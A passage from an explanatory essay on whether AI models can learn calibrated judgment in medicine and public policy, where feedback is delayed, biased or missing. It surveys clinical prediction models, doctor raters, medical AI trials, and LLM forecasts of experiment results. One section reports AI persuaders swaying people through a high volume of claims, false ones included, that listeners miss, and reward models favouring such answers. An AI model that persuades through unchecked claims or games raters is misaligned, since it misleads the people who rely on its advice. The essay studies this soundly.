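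A calibration check would catch the problem, since the model predicts 40% survival and only 25% of patients survive. But a common response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent records. The retrained model would predict 25%, which is now correct. That would give the hospital even more reason to withhold the treatment, so the model, like the typhoid physician, would make its own forecasts come true.

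Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to guide treatment is useless for that purpose. If the same forecast for each group was right both times, each group's outcomes stayed the same, so either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference. A useful model will therefore often look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a 20% risk of a heart attack, and their doctors respond with drugs that cut the risk to 12%. The forecasts now look too high, and a manager who judged the model by its calibration might withdraw it.

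These proofs cover a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations in which harmful, self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, but they didn't count how many hospitals use such models. Doctors do use forecasts to decide whom to treat. In small cell lung cancer, for example, the Manchester score is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that their doctors expect to be futile. If that expectation is wrong, untreated patients' deaths will seem to confirm it.

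Calibration still has value in medicine, but a clinical probability needs to specify a treatment. A hospital can act on "a 20% risk of death if we send her home" and, in principle, test it. It can't do either with "a 20% risk of death" alone, because the risk depends on what the doctors do next. The surest test of whether a model helps is to give it to a randomly chosen group of clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

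### Cost in place of need

A record can also be complete and accurate but measure the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that picked patients for extra help with complex health needs. Hospital records don't include need, so the algorithm predicted each patient's future costs instead. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts that Black patients at the hospital had lower costs partly because they had worse access to care, and that the algorithm treated lower costs as a sign of better health.

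Suppose two equally ill patients each need $10,000 of care next year. One receives all of it, but the other can't easily get to a clinic and receives only $6,000 worth. A model that predicts spending of $10,000 and $6,000 would match the hospital's accounts exactly, but it would rank the second patient as less needy.

In Obermeyer's data, removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The data came from one algorithm at one academic medical center, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues later built a fairer and more accurate version. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of error by training the model to predict a better target, if someone has recorded one.

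Recorded diagnoses can also be stand-ins. The diagnosis on a discharge form is what the doctors concluded, and if they were wrong and nobody found out, the mistake stays in the record as a fact. A model trained on these forms learns to predict doctors' opinions, including some of the wrong ones.

### Can doctors grade a model's confidence?

If patient records are misleading, developers can instead train the model on doctors' preferences. But physicians' estimates of the probability of pneumonia suggest that many doctors would have trouble noticing a model's overconfidence.

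In a 2013 experiment, 118 American general internists diagnosed two easier written cases and two harder ones. They also rated how confident they were in their diagnoses:

| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

Accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, but confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so those who were confident but wrong may have been less likely to be corrected.

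The same pattern appeared among doctors in specialist training. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, differences in residents' average confidence explained only about 3% of the differences in their average accuracy. But the cases they misdiagnosed had seemed more complex to them and had taken more effort. Their sense of difficulty therefore contained information about their mistakes that their confidence ratings didn't capture well.

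These experiments tested doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses, so applying the results to how doctors would rate a model requires an inference. Suppose a model offers two versions of the same diagnosis for a hard case, one with 65% confidence and the other with 10%. A doctor who would have felt about 65% sure will probably find the first version sensible and the second timid, although 10% is much closer to the actual accuracy on cases like the harder pair. A reward model trained on such choices would learn the doctors' overconfidence along with their medical knowledge.

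Doctors also miss plain factual errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter article, summarizes two experiments from 2026. In the first, junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o and caught only 15.8% of its invented claims. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient. In the second, physicians with 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed cases with help from a language model. They were right 76% of the time when some of its advice contained errors, compared with 90% in the control group. Experienced doctors with time to check might do better, and neither experiment involved rating answers to train a model. But developers shouldn't assume that raters can catch a model's errors because they have medical degrees.

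Grading depends less on a rater's instincts when doctors write down in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, does this with 5,000 health conversations and criteria developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. For a message about crushing chest pain, a criterion might award points for telling the person to call an ambulance. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

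Written criteria make it harder for a model to score well by sounding confident, and they can reward it for expressing uncertainty. But HealthBench conversations have no later diagnosis, such as a heart attack or indigestion, to check the model's estimate against, so the criteria can't show whether a stated 70% should have been 40%.

The criteria also depend on what their writers know. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators reviewed 1,469 AI responses from African primary care and found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 3.4%. In one case, the model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters. An evaluator from a sea-level city could easily have approved the warning.

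### What the strongest results measure

Medical AI systems have posted impressive results, but researchers have scored them against very different standards:

| System | Scored against | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's MAI-DxO, very hard simulated cases | The published diagnosis | 83% correct | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, more typical emergency cases | The expected diagnosis | 80% correct | 47% |
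| An OpenAI model, emergency room patients | The correct diagnosis or one close to it | 67% correct | 55% |
| AI-supported mammography in Sweden | Cancers found at screening or before the next one | 80.5% detected | 73.8% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses with probabilities, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading theory. In the simulation, the system starts with two or three sentences about a patient from a case published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, then asks questions and orders tests. A second model answers from the full case file and makes up a plausible result for any test the file doesn't include. A third model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one,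 using a five-point scale that physicians wrote. Physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the third model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

The scoring is therefore much better than a popularity vote, and the lead over physicians is large. The physicians who scored 36% could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that those without them scored 22%, and that Microsoft compared its system with individual doctors, not teams of specialists.

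The journal chose the hard cases because they were instructive, and each ended in a firm diagnosis. In one, a newborn's low blood sugar came from a hormone-producing tumor. A doctor in an ordinary clinic rarely sees such a tumor, but sees many patients whose symptoms go away unexplained. A model that learned its probabilities from the journal cases would expect far too many rare diseases. The emergency cases are a better guide, but they are also simulations.

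The emergency room result comes from 76 real patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports the percentages in the table, which give the AI a lead of about nine patients.

The Swedish mammography trial has the best feedback of the four. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to have their scans read with or without AI support. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which revealed many of the cases that readers had wrongly cleared. Biopsy records alone would have missed those cases, just as the hospital missed clots in patients it never scanned. AI support raised the share of cancers found at screening without causing more false alarms. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but this could easily have been due to chance.

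None of these headline figures measures calibration. Nori and colleagues report accuracy and cost, even though MAI-DxO is supposed to stop testing and commit to a diagnosis once it is certain enough. It would stop too soon if it were overconfident and order needless biopsies if it were underconfident, and counting correct diagnoses doesn't show how often either happens.

### Better ratings, similar outcomes

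Two studies of one tool in Kenya show how far doctors' ratings and patients' outcomes can diverge. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinicians' notes to a language model as they type. A green light means no concerns, yellow offers advice, and red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing.

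*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey thought it had improved their care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model ran the tool.

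*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a stricter test published in 2026, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. According to the medical reference service epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which group a visit came from again preferred the AI group's work, finding more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the AI group's odds of failure were 23% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

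The tool may still have been useful despite this result. The interval includes a substantial benefit, though the trial report concludes that any benefit is probably modest. The outcome measure may also have been too narrow. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom a clinical officer was about to treat for a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. Catching the defect could matter enormously to the boy, but missing it might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks.

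The gap between ratings and outcomes still matters for training. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. At that rate, the trial's AI group would have had about 340 fewer errors, but it had 102 failures, compared with 94 in the slightly smaller control group. Most errors in primary care apparently do little harm within two weeks, because most patients get better anyway. Training on physicians' ratings would reward a model for preventing all 340 errors, whether or not doing so made any difference to patients.

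Replacing the physicians with AI raters could widen the gap. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review the visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign of improving practice. It could be, but clinicians may only have learned which details to type to avoid an alert.

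Training on the outcomes instead would give the model too little information. The trial recorded 196 treatment failures among 9,347 patients, or about one in 48. A model that gave every patient a 2% risk would be well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.02, but it wouldn't help decide which patients to call back. To learn which patients are at risk, a model would need far more failures than a trial of this size can provide.

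### Which clinical tasks have good feedback?

Medicine contains both kind and wicked environments, sometimes in the same appointment. The quality of the feedback depends on the question:

| Question | Feedback | What the feedback leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What will this X-ray or blood test show? | The result, within hours or days | Patients nobody tested |
| Does this mammogram show cancer? | Biopsies, and cancers that appear before the next screening | Whether a detected cancer would ever have caused harm |
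| What is wrong with this emergency patient? | The later diagnosis, if anyone sends it back | Mistakes that nobody discovered |
| Who needs extra care? | Visits and spending | Needs that never led to a visit |
| Can this patient safely go home? | What happened to patients whom doctors sent home | What would have happened to those they kept |
| Which treatment would work better? | The result of the treatment given | The result of the other treatment |
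| Was this advice to a worried parent right? | Often only a rating | What happened to the child |

For the first two questions, a developer could train a model with a proper scoring rule and reasonably expect calibrated answers for the kinds of patients who get tested. The pediatricians in the earlier X-ray study became better calibrated with experience under similar conditions. For the discharge and treatment questions, randomized trials can supply the information that ordinary records lack, but only for the treatments and patients they include. They also give reliable averages much more readily than reliable risks for one person.

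Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, EconoTimes reports. The system badly needs to be tested on ordinary patients instead of journal cases. But if a physician and the system disagree about a patient, the researchers would have to follow the patient to find out which of them was right.

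## Can a model learn policy judgment when the alternative is never observed?

When a doctor chooses a treatment, other patients with the same illness may be getting a different one, and someone can compare the results. A government that raises the retirement age raises it for everyone. Nobody sees how the country would have fared over the same years without the reform, so nobody knows how much of what followed was due to it.

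The effects may also take a decade to appear, and few other countries will have tried the same thing in similar conditions. People who agree about every consequence may still disagree about whether the reform worked, because one cares most about public finances and another about bricklayers in their sixties. In one respect, a policy adviser's task is harder than that of Tetlock's political experts, who had to predict what would happen but not what difference a choice would make.

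### Wicked problems and wicked environments

"Wicked" has another meaning in public policy. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the term "wicked problems" in a 1973 article on planning. Levine's *can AI solve "wicked problems"?* summarizes their ten criteria. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no end point, and its solutions are good or bad instead of true or false. Much of the difficulty comes from people wanting different things.

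A learning environment is wicked when its feedback is faulty, and this can happen even when everyone agrees on the goal. Everyone on the typhoid ward, for example, wanted the patients to stay healthy. Conversely, a town that closes its main street to cars can measure accidents and shop sales within months, but residents who accept all the figures may still disagree about whether to reopen it to cars.

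The two ideas overlap because some of Rittel and Webber's criteria concern feedback. They held that planners can't test a solution, experiment ethically, or generalize from one unique problem to the next. That describes pension reform fairly well, but it is too strong for policies such as reminder letters, which governments test on thousands of people.

### How many cases does a lesson take?

Suppose reforms of some kind achieve their aim 60% of the time, and an adviser wants to know whether a new design raises that to 70%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 60%. The number of comparable cases she needs is

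[1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 180.

If she doesn't already know the 60% figure and has to compare two designs, she needs about 356 cases of each. Larger differences take fewer cases to detect, and she could distinguish 80% from a known 60% with about 42.

The US Federal Reserve takes more than 22 years to make 180 scheduled interest-rate decisions, and decisions a few weeks apart aren't fully independent cases. A country may overhaul its pension system only once in a generation.

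A language model can draw on reforms from every country, but it has to judge which lessons apply elsewhere. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, tested this with findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers. In one task, 19 models were given a result from one setting, such as a larger subsidy raising insurance take-up in a Chinese province, and predicted the result of a comparable study in another setting. Their average accuracy was 75%, but repeating the first result every time would have scored 70%. When the two results differed, the example misled the models, and their average accuracy fell to 44%, about 12 points lower than when they were given no example.

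Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, getting 81% of the cases where the results differed right, so not all models share this weakness. On a small sample of the questions, three economists got 47% of such cases right and the commercial models got 36%. Across the tasks, models correctly identified only 19% of the effects that the original study had found statistically insignificant. This is a serious weakness in an adviser, who often needs to say that a policy probably won't do much.

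### When an accurate forecast gives bad advice

A forecaster's estimates of how likely a recession is with and without an interest rate cut can both be perfectly calibrated and still point to the wrong policy choice. Central banks tend to cut rates when they expect a downturn, so recessions may be more common after cuts even if cuts help prevent them.

With invented numbers, 200 decisions might look like this:

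| What the bank sees | What it does | Decisions | Followed by recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of trouble | Cuts | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Signs of trouble | Holds | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| No signs of trouble | Cuts | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| No signs of trouble | Holds | 80 | 8 (10%) |

A cut lowers the risk of recession in both situations, but recessions follow 33 of the 100 cuts and only 18 of the 100 holds. A model that knows what the bank did, but not what it saw, gets its best Brier score by forecasting 33% after a cut and 18% after a hold. A finance minister who took those numbers as advice would oppose rate cuts. If the bank then held rates every time, recessions would follow 30% of its decisions, compared with 22.5% if it always cut.

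More training data wouldn't help, because we see what follows a cut only when the bank makes one, which it does mostly in bad times. A model that saw the same warning signs as the bank could learn the correct figures in the table. But in practice, officials know things that aren't in the public record, just as the doctors in the blood clot example could see which patients looked ill.

The short-range forecasting contests don't test for this error, since most of their questions are about what will happen. De Neufville points out that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why it is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

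Researchers can sometimes use places that didn't adopt a policy to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose reading scores rise by 4 points in states that ban phones in schools and by 3 points in states that don't. If scores would have risen equally in both groups without the bans, the bans added 1 point. But nobody can observe how scores would have changed without the bans in the states that passed them, and a state may have passed its ban because its schools were already getting worse.

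### Experiments supply the missing alternative

A randomized experiment removes the link between the choice and the circumstances. Suppose a city has 20,000 residents with unpaid fines and sends a reminder letter to a randomly chosen half. If 22% of those who get the letter pay, and 20% of the others do, the letter raised payment by about 2 percentage points, with some error due to chance. A developer can show a model the plan for such an experiment, ask it to predict the effect, and score the prediction against the result, so that the feedback is about the difference the policy made.

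*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of this kind. It had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments and calculated the effects from the simulated answers. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. An expanded version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory alone can't explain it. In 15 very large experiments that tested many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

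GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, an error that correlation doesn't measure. If three policies raise savings by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 3, 6 and 9 points have a perfect correlation with the truth. A government could use those forecasts to choose the best policy, but they would badly mislead it about whether any of the policies was worth the cost.

Field experiments take place in people's ordinary lives, so they are closer to real policy. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 of them, with more difficulty on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Those experiments came from well-known economics papers, which may have been in a model's training data.

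Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, provides a stricter test of effect size. Vivalt gave general-purpose models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomized, whose results came out after the models' knowledge ended. The models had no access to the internet. The table shows average squared errors on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, with effects measured in standard deviations:

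| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, that is about 5 points. Some of the error came from chance in the experiments. On the questions where Vivalt could estimate this noise, subtracting it reduced GPT-6 Astra's error from 0.024 to 0.015.

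The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside the range, but for GPT-5.1 only 65% did. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the width of a range partly indicated how hard the result was to predict. This is the best evidence so far that a model can give calibrated estimates of a policy's effects.

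Vivalt's questions cover a favourable selection of policies, however. Vivalt began with 14,103 possible questions from 39 papers and kept 1,459 across all periods, dropping the rest mostly because they had no clearly matching result. Models tended to do better on studies with longer plans, but a minister's proposal rarely comes with a detailed plan for measuring its effects. No one can randomize a country's interest rate or constitution either, so good forecasts about reminder letters and training programmes are only indirect evidence of good judgment about those decisions.

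A model might also predict effects well without understanding the policy, by learning that some outcomes are easier to change than others. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested for this in medicine, using 7,207 registered trials. Models trained on the registry had 21% to 29% less error than always guessing the average effect, but they did no better than versions that weren't given the treatment being tested. The same test on Vivalt's questions would show how much the economic forecasts depend on the policy itself.

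### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Developers can also train models on data from experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 210 studies. On studies outside the training data, their best model matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than it had before training.

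Matching people's answers isn't the same as predicting an effect, though. Suppose support for a carbon tax averages 50 out of 100 among people who read nothing and 52 among those who read an argument for it:

| | Read nothing | Read the argument | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Model A | 46 | 48 | +2 |
| Model B | 51 | 51 | 0 |

A developer who rewarded realistic answers would choose Model B because its answers are much closer to people's actual answers, even though only Model A gets the effect right.

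*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found this problem in simulations of a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models' answers were about as realistic as predictions from simple statistical formulas fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating treatment effects were about twice as large. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, these errors grew in eight of nine comparisons.

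The models were worst at predicting what people did, as opposed to what they said. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in the simulations, so the simulations greatly overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. These were small, older models, and they simulated individuals, whereas Vivalt's models forecast the effects directly. The results are a good reason to reward a model for how accurately it predicts the effect itself.

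### Published successes mislead experts too

Economists and behavioural scientists have had the same opportunity to learn from experiments, and much of what they read is selective. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, studied nudges, which are small changes such as a clearer letter or a timely reminder. They compared trials in academic journals with the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that test such changes for American federal and local government. They also asked people to predict the nudge units' results:

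| | Average increase in take-up, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 26 trials in academic journals | 8.7 |
| 126 nudge unit trials | 1.4 |
| Median forecast for the nudge unit trials | 4 |
| Median forecast by nudge practitioners | 1.95 |

The journal trials were much smaller, so a typical one could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 points for a nudge unit trial. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. A nudge that really added 1 point would therefore have reached a journal mainly when luck made it look far more effective. The nudge units also used different methods, such as letters instead of conversations, which may explain part of the gap.

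The size of the error can determine whether a policy is worthwhile. If a campaign costs $100,000 and reaches 100,000 people, and the sign-up rate rises by 8.7 points, each additional sign-up costs about $11. If the rate rises by 1.4 points, each costs about $71.

Practitioners' forecasts were more accurate than academics', probably because practitioners had seen trials that failed. A model trained only on journals would have the same disadvantage as the academics. Training on complete trial records, including the disappointing results, would correct this at little cost.

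Expertise hasn't helped forecasters much in other studies. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about research projects. The average forecast was informative but too high, experts in a field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists often did worse than simple rules. An AI system therefore doesn't need to be very good to compete with these experts. But Vivalt compared the AI models with statistical benchmarks, not with people forecasting the same results, so it isn't yet clear how far ahead of experts the newest models are.

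### When approval measures persuasion

Most policy advice never leads to an experiment, so a developer may instead ask people which answer they find better. As in the merger example, this works only to the extent that raters can check the answers. For advice about a one-off reform, raters can check some of the stated facts but almost never the predicted effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 18,978 online conversations in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's views or raise donations. On policy questions, AI shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had researched them in advance. Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters.

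The AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated with feeling well informed as true ones were.

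Limiting the AI's messages lowered people's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably favour long answers with many claims, whether or not the policy would work. However, these people weren't rating answers to train a model, and the AI had instructions to persuade them.

Waiting before collecting the ratings might help a little, because AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. But that decline isn't evidence about the policy, and by then a government may have acted on the advice.

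### Which parts of policy advice can be scored?

Suppose a model forecasts that a higher minimum wage would give 100,000 workers an extra $1,000 a year each and put 2,000 people out of work. One minister considers a lost job as bad as $30,000 in lost pay. She supports the increase because the total harm, $60 million, is less than the $100 million gain. Another puts the harm of a lost job at $60,000, or $120 million in total, and opposes it. They can accept the same forecast, and no later outcome could show which of them weighed the jobs correctly.

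A model can still help both ministers by calculating the point at which the decision changes, here $50,000 per job. If better evidence doubled the expected job losses to 4,000, that threshold would fall to $25,000, and the first minister would have to change her mind too. A model that answers only "raise it" or "don't raise it" mixes the forecast with the weighing, so nobody can score the forecast, which is the part that could be wrong.

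People's political views can also affect how they judge the facts, and models may pick this up. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on published findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. On average, the models were right 70% of the time when the evidence favoured the interventionist view and 60% when it favoured the market view. The gap was widest in healthcare and almost absent in trade. Two Claude models leaned slightly the other way.

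This gap is weaker evidence of ideology than it looks. The interventionist view was correct in 58% of these cases, so a model with no political leaning that chose this view 58% of the time when unsure would also do better where it was correct. If the model had learned 40% of the answers and guessed the rest this way, it would score about 75% where the interventionist view was correct and 65% on the other cases, which is nearly the same gap. But its mistakes would be split equally between the two directions. The real models' mistakes leaned towards intervention by about 2 in every 100 for commercial models and 7 in every 100 for open ones, so some bias may remain, especially in the open models.

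Approval has a more legitimate role in questions of value than in questions of fact. If most people in a country would accept some job losses in return for higher pay, that is relevant to what its government should do. But the raters who train a model are not that country's voters and have no authority to decide for them. Levine worries that people will accept AI's answers to such questions because they arrive instantly and cost little, and lose something valuable by no longer making the decisions themselves.

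Facts can still be hard to check after they are separated from values. The forecast that 2,000 people will lose their jobs compares the country with the higher wage to the same country without it, and only one of these will exist. A developer can score the forecast if an experiment or a similar neighbouring region can stand in for the missing case. Without such a comparison, later job figures will also reflect everything else that happened to the economy.

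## What can a model learn from when outcomes never arrive?

Suppose a government uses a model to forecast whether a pension reform will reduce the deficit over the next 20 years. The model gives a probability of 90%, but only 70% of similar reforms succeed. Known outcomes would expose the error, because forecasts of 90% would then have an average Brier score of 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% every time. But nobody will have those outcomes in time to train the model. Its developer can hope that calibration learned on other questions carries over to this one, or can train the model on a substitute for the outcome.

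### Does calibration carry over?

Chandak and colleagues found that training OpenForecaster to forecast the answers to resolved news questions also improved its calibration on three tests that don't involve forecasting. These were SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts; MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions from many subjects; and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The model had no articles to read during these tests, so better evidence can't explain the improvement.

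But training on one type of forecasting question did little to improve forecasts on another. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Manifold, its score on open-ended questions rose only from −0.009 to 0.004, compared with 0.086 after training on the same number of open-ended news questions. Training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts either.

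Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested transfer in more detail. GPT-4.1-mini answered each training question several times, and the researchers recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They then measured how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. If the model gave the same answer nine times out of ten, but such answers were right only 60% of the time, it learned to state 60% confidence.

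On new questions from the three training subjects, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from between 42 and 75 percentage points to between 4 and 8. Gains on unfamiliar subjects were much smaller. Another copy also practised choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and it did better:

| Unfamiliar questions | ECE before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained on both tasks |
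|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 10 | 18 | 13 |
| Medicine | 23 | 18 | 15 |
| Law | 33 | 20 | 15 |

Discrimination improved on all three. But training a model only to compare questions didn't make it better at stating its confidence, or vice versa, so neither kind of training taught the model a general ability to judge how likely it is to be right.

Calibration on the misconceptions got worse, perhaps because training lowered the model's confidence too much. Suppose answers given with 90% confidence are right half the time in the training subjects, so the model learns to give 50% instead. If such answers are right 80% of the time in a new subject, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 30. GPT-4.1-mini had been very overconfident in its training subjects but was off by only 10 points on the misconceptions, so a correction that suited the training subjects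 could easily have been too strong.

*BaseCal* (2026) attributes the failure of temperature scaling on unfamiliar questions to a similar problem. Temperature scaling fits the model's confidence to its accuracy on one set of questions, but accuracy varies between sets. The *BaseCal* method instead recovers the better calibration of the model's pre-trained version, without an answer key. Its expected calibration error differed by only 0.05 points on average between familiar and unfamiliar question sets.

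Other tests have had mixed results. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, though sizeable errors remained. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with their combined reward, its average ECE on five unfamiliar sets fell from 45 points to 25. A version that first imitated written examples of reasoning about uncertainty reached an ECE of 18, but it answered only 44% of those questions correctly, compared with 51% for the version without that step.

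Methods for improving calibration also sometimes fail to transfer to new subjects. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to read a model's confidence from its internal activity, and found no stable benefit when a method trained on one of factual recall, logic or mathematics was applied to another. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on whether answers were correct lost its advantage over other methods when the questions changed from trivia to biomedicine.

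Calibration therefore does carry over, but only partly, and the results so far favour training on varied subjects and tasks.

### Why these tests are only indirect evidence

All of these tests use questions with known answers, because answers to other questions can't be scored. Suppose that when a model assigns 80% confidence to its answers, it is right 80% of the time on questions that someone can settle and 50% of the time on questions that nobody can. Its measured calibration will be perfect, and would still be perfect if the second figure were 20% or 95%. A developer can use the test to estimate the second figure only by assuming that the two kinds of question are alike or, in Hogarth's terms, that the learning and target settings match.

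They may not be alike. On a trivia question, a model is mostly uncertain about whether it has learned the fact. If it hasn't, its answers tend to vary between attempts, which is a useful warning. On the pension reform, it may give the same answer ten times because everything it has read repeats the same economic argument. Its consistency would then come from the uniformity of its sources and wouldn't show that deficits are predictable.

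Paleka and colleagues warn more generally that a good score on a forecasting benchmark may not mean good forecasts in the real world, partly because benchmark questions are unrepresentative. Developers could at least get more relevant evidence by training a model on questions that resolve within a month and testing it on questions that take three months, a year and three years. If the model stayed calibrated at every step, people would have more reason to trust its ten-year forecasts. If its errors grew steadily, the trend would give a rough idea of how far to trust it. Human expertise is uneven, so developers shouldn't assume that calibration will hold up.

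Steyvers and colleagues also tested what a model can learn without an answer key. They trained copies of GPT-4.1-mini to state how often the model's answers agreed with one another, without converting this into a rate of correct answers. These copies separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but their ECE was 23 to 40 points, instead of 4 to 8. The model's own answers contained enough information to rank them by how likely they were to be correct, but the answer key was needed to estimate that likelihood.

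The same limit applies to substitutes for outcomes. Some contain evidence about pension reforms, so they could move the pension forecast from 90% towards 70%. Others only recombine the existing beliefs of the model and its raters.

### Ratings given in hindsight

Raters often reward a pleasing answer because they haven't yet seen its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had them rate advice after seeing its consequences, which could be simulated. In their main example, a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution has to ask a chatbot, because only the chatbot can see every product's features. The shopper then decides whether to buy and rates the chatbot. In ordinary preference-based training, the shopper gives the rating straight after the conversation. In RLHS, a model first simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering that the new television isn't 8K.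 A language model also played the shopper during training.

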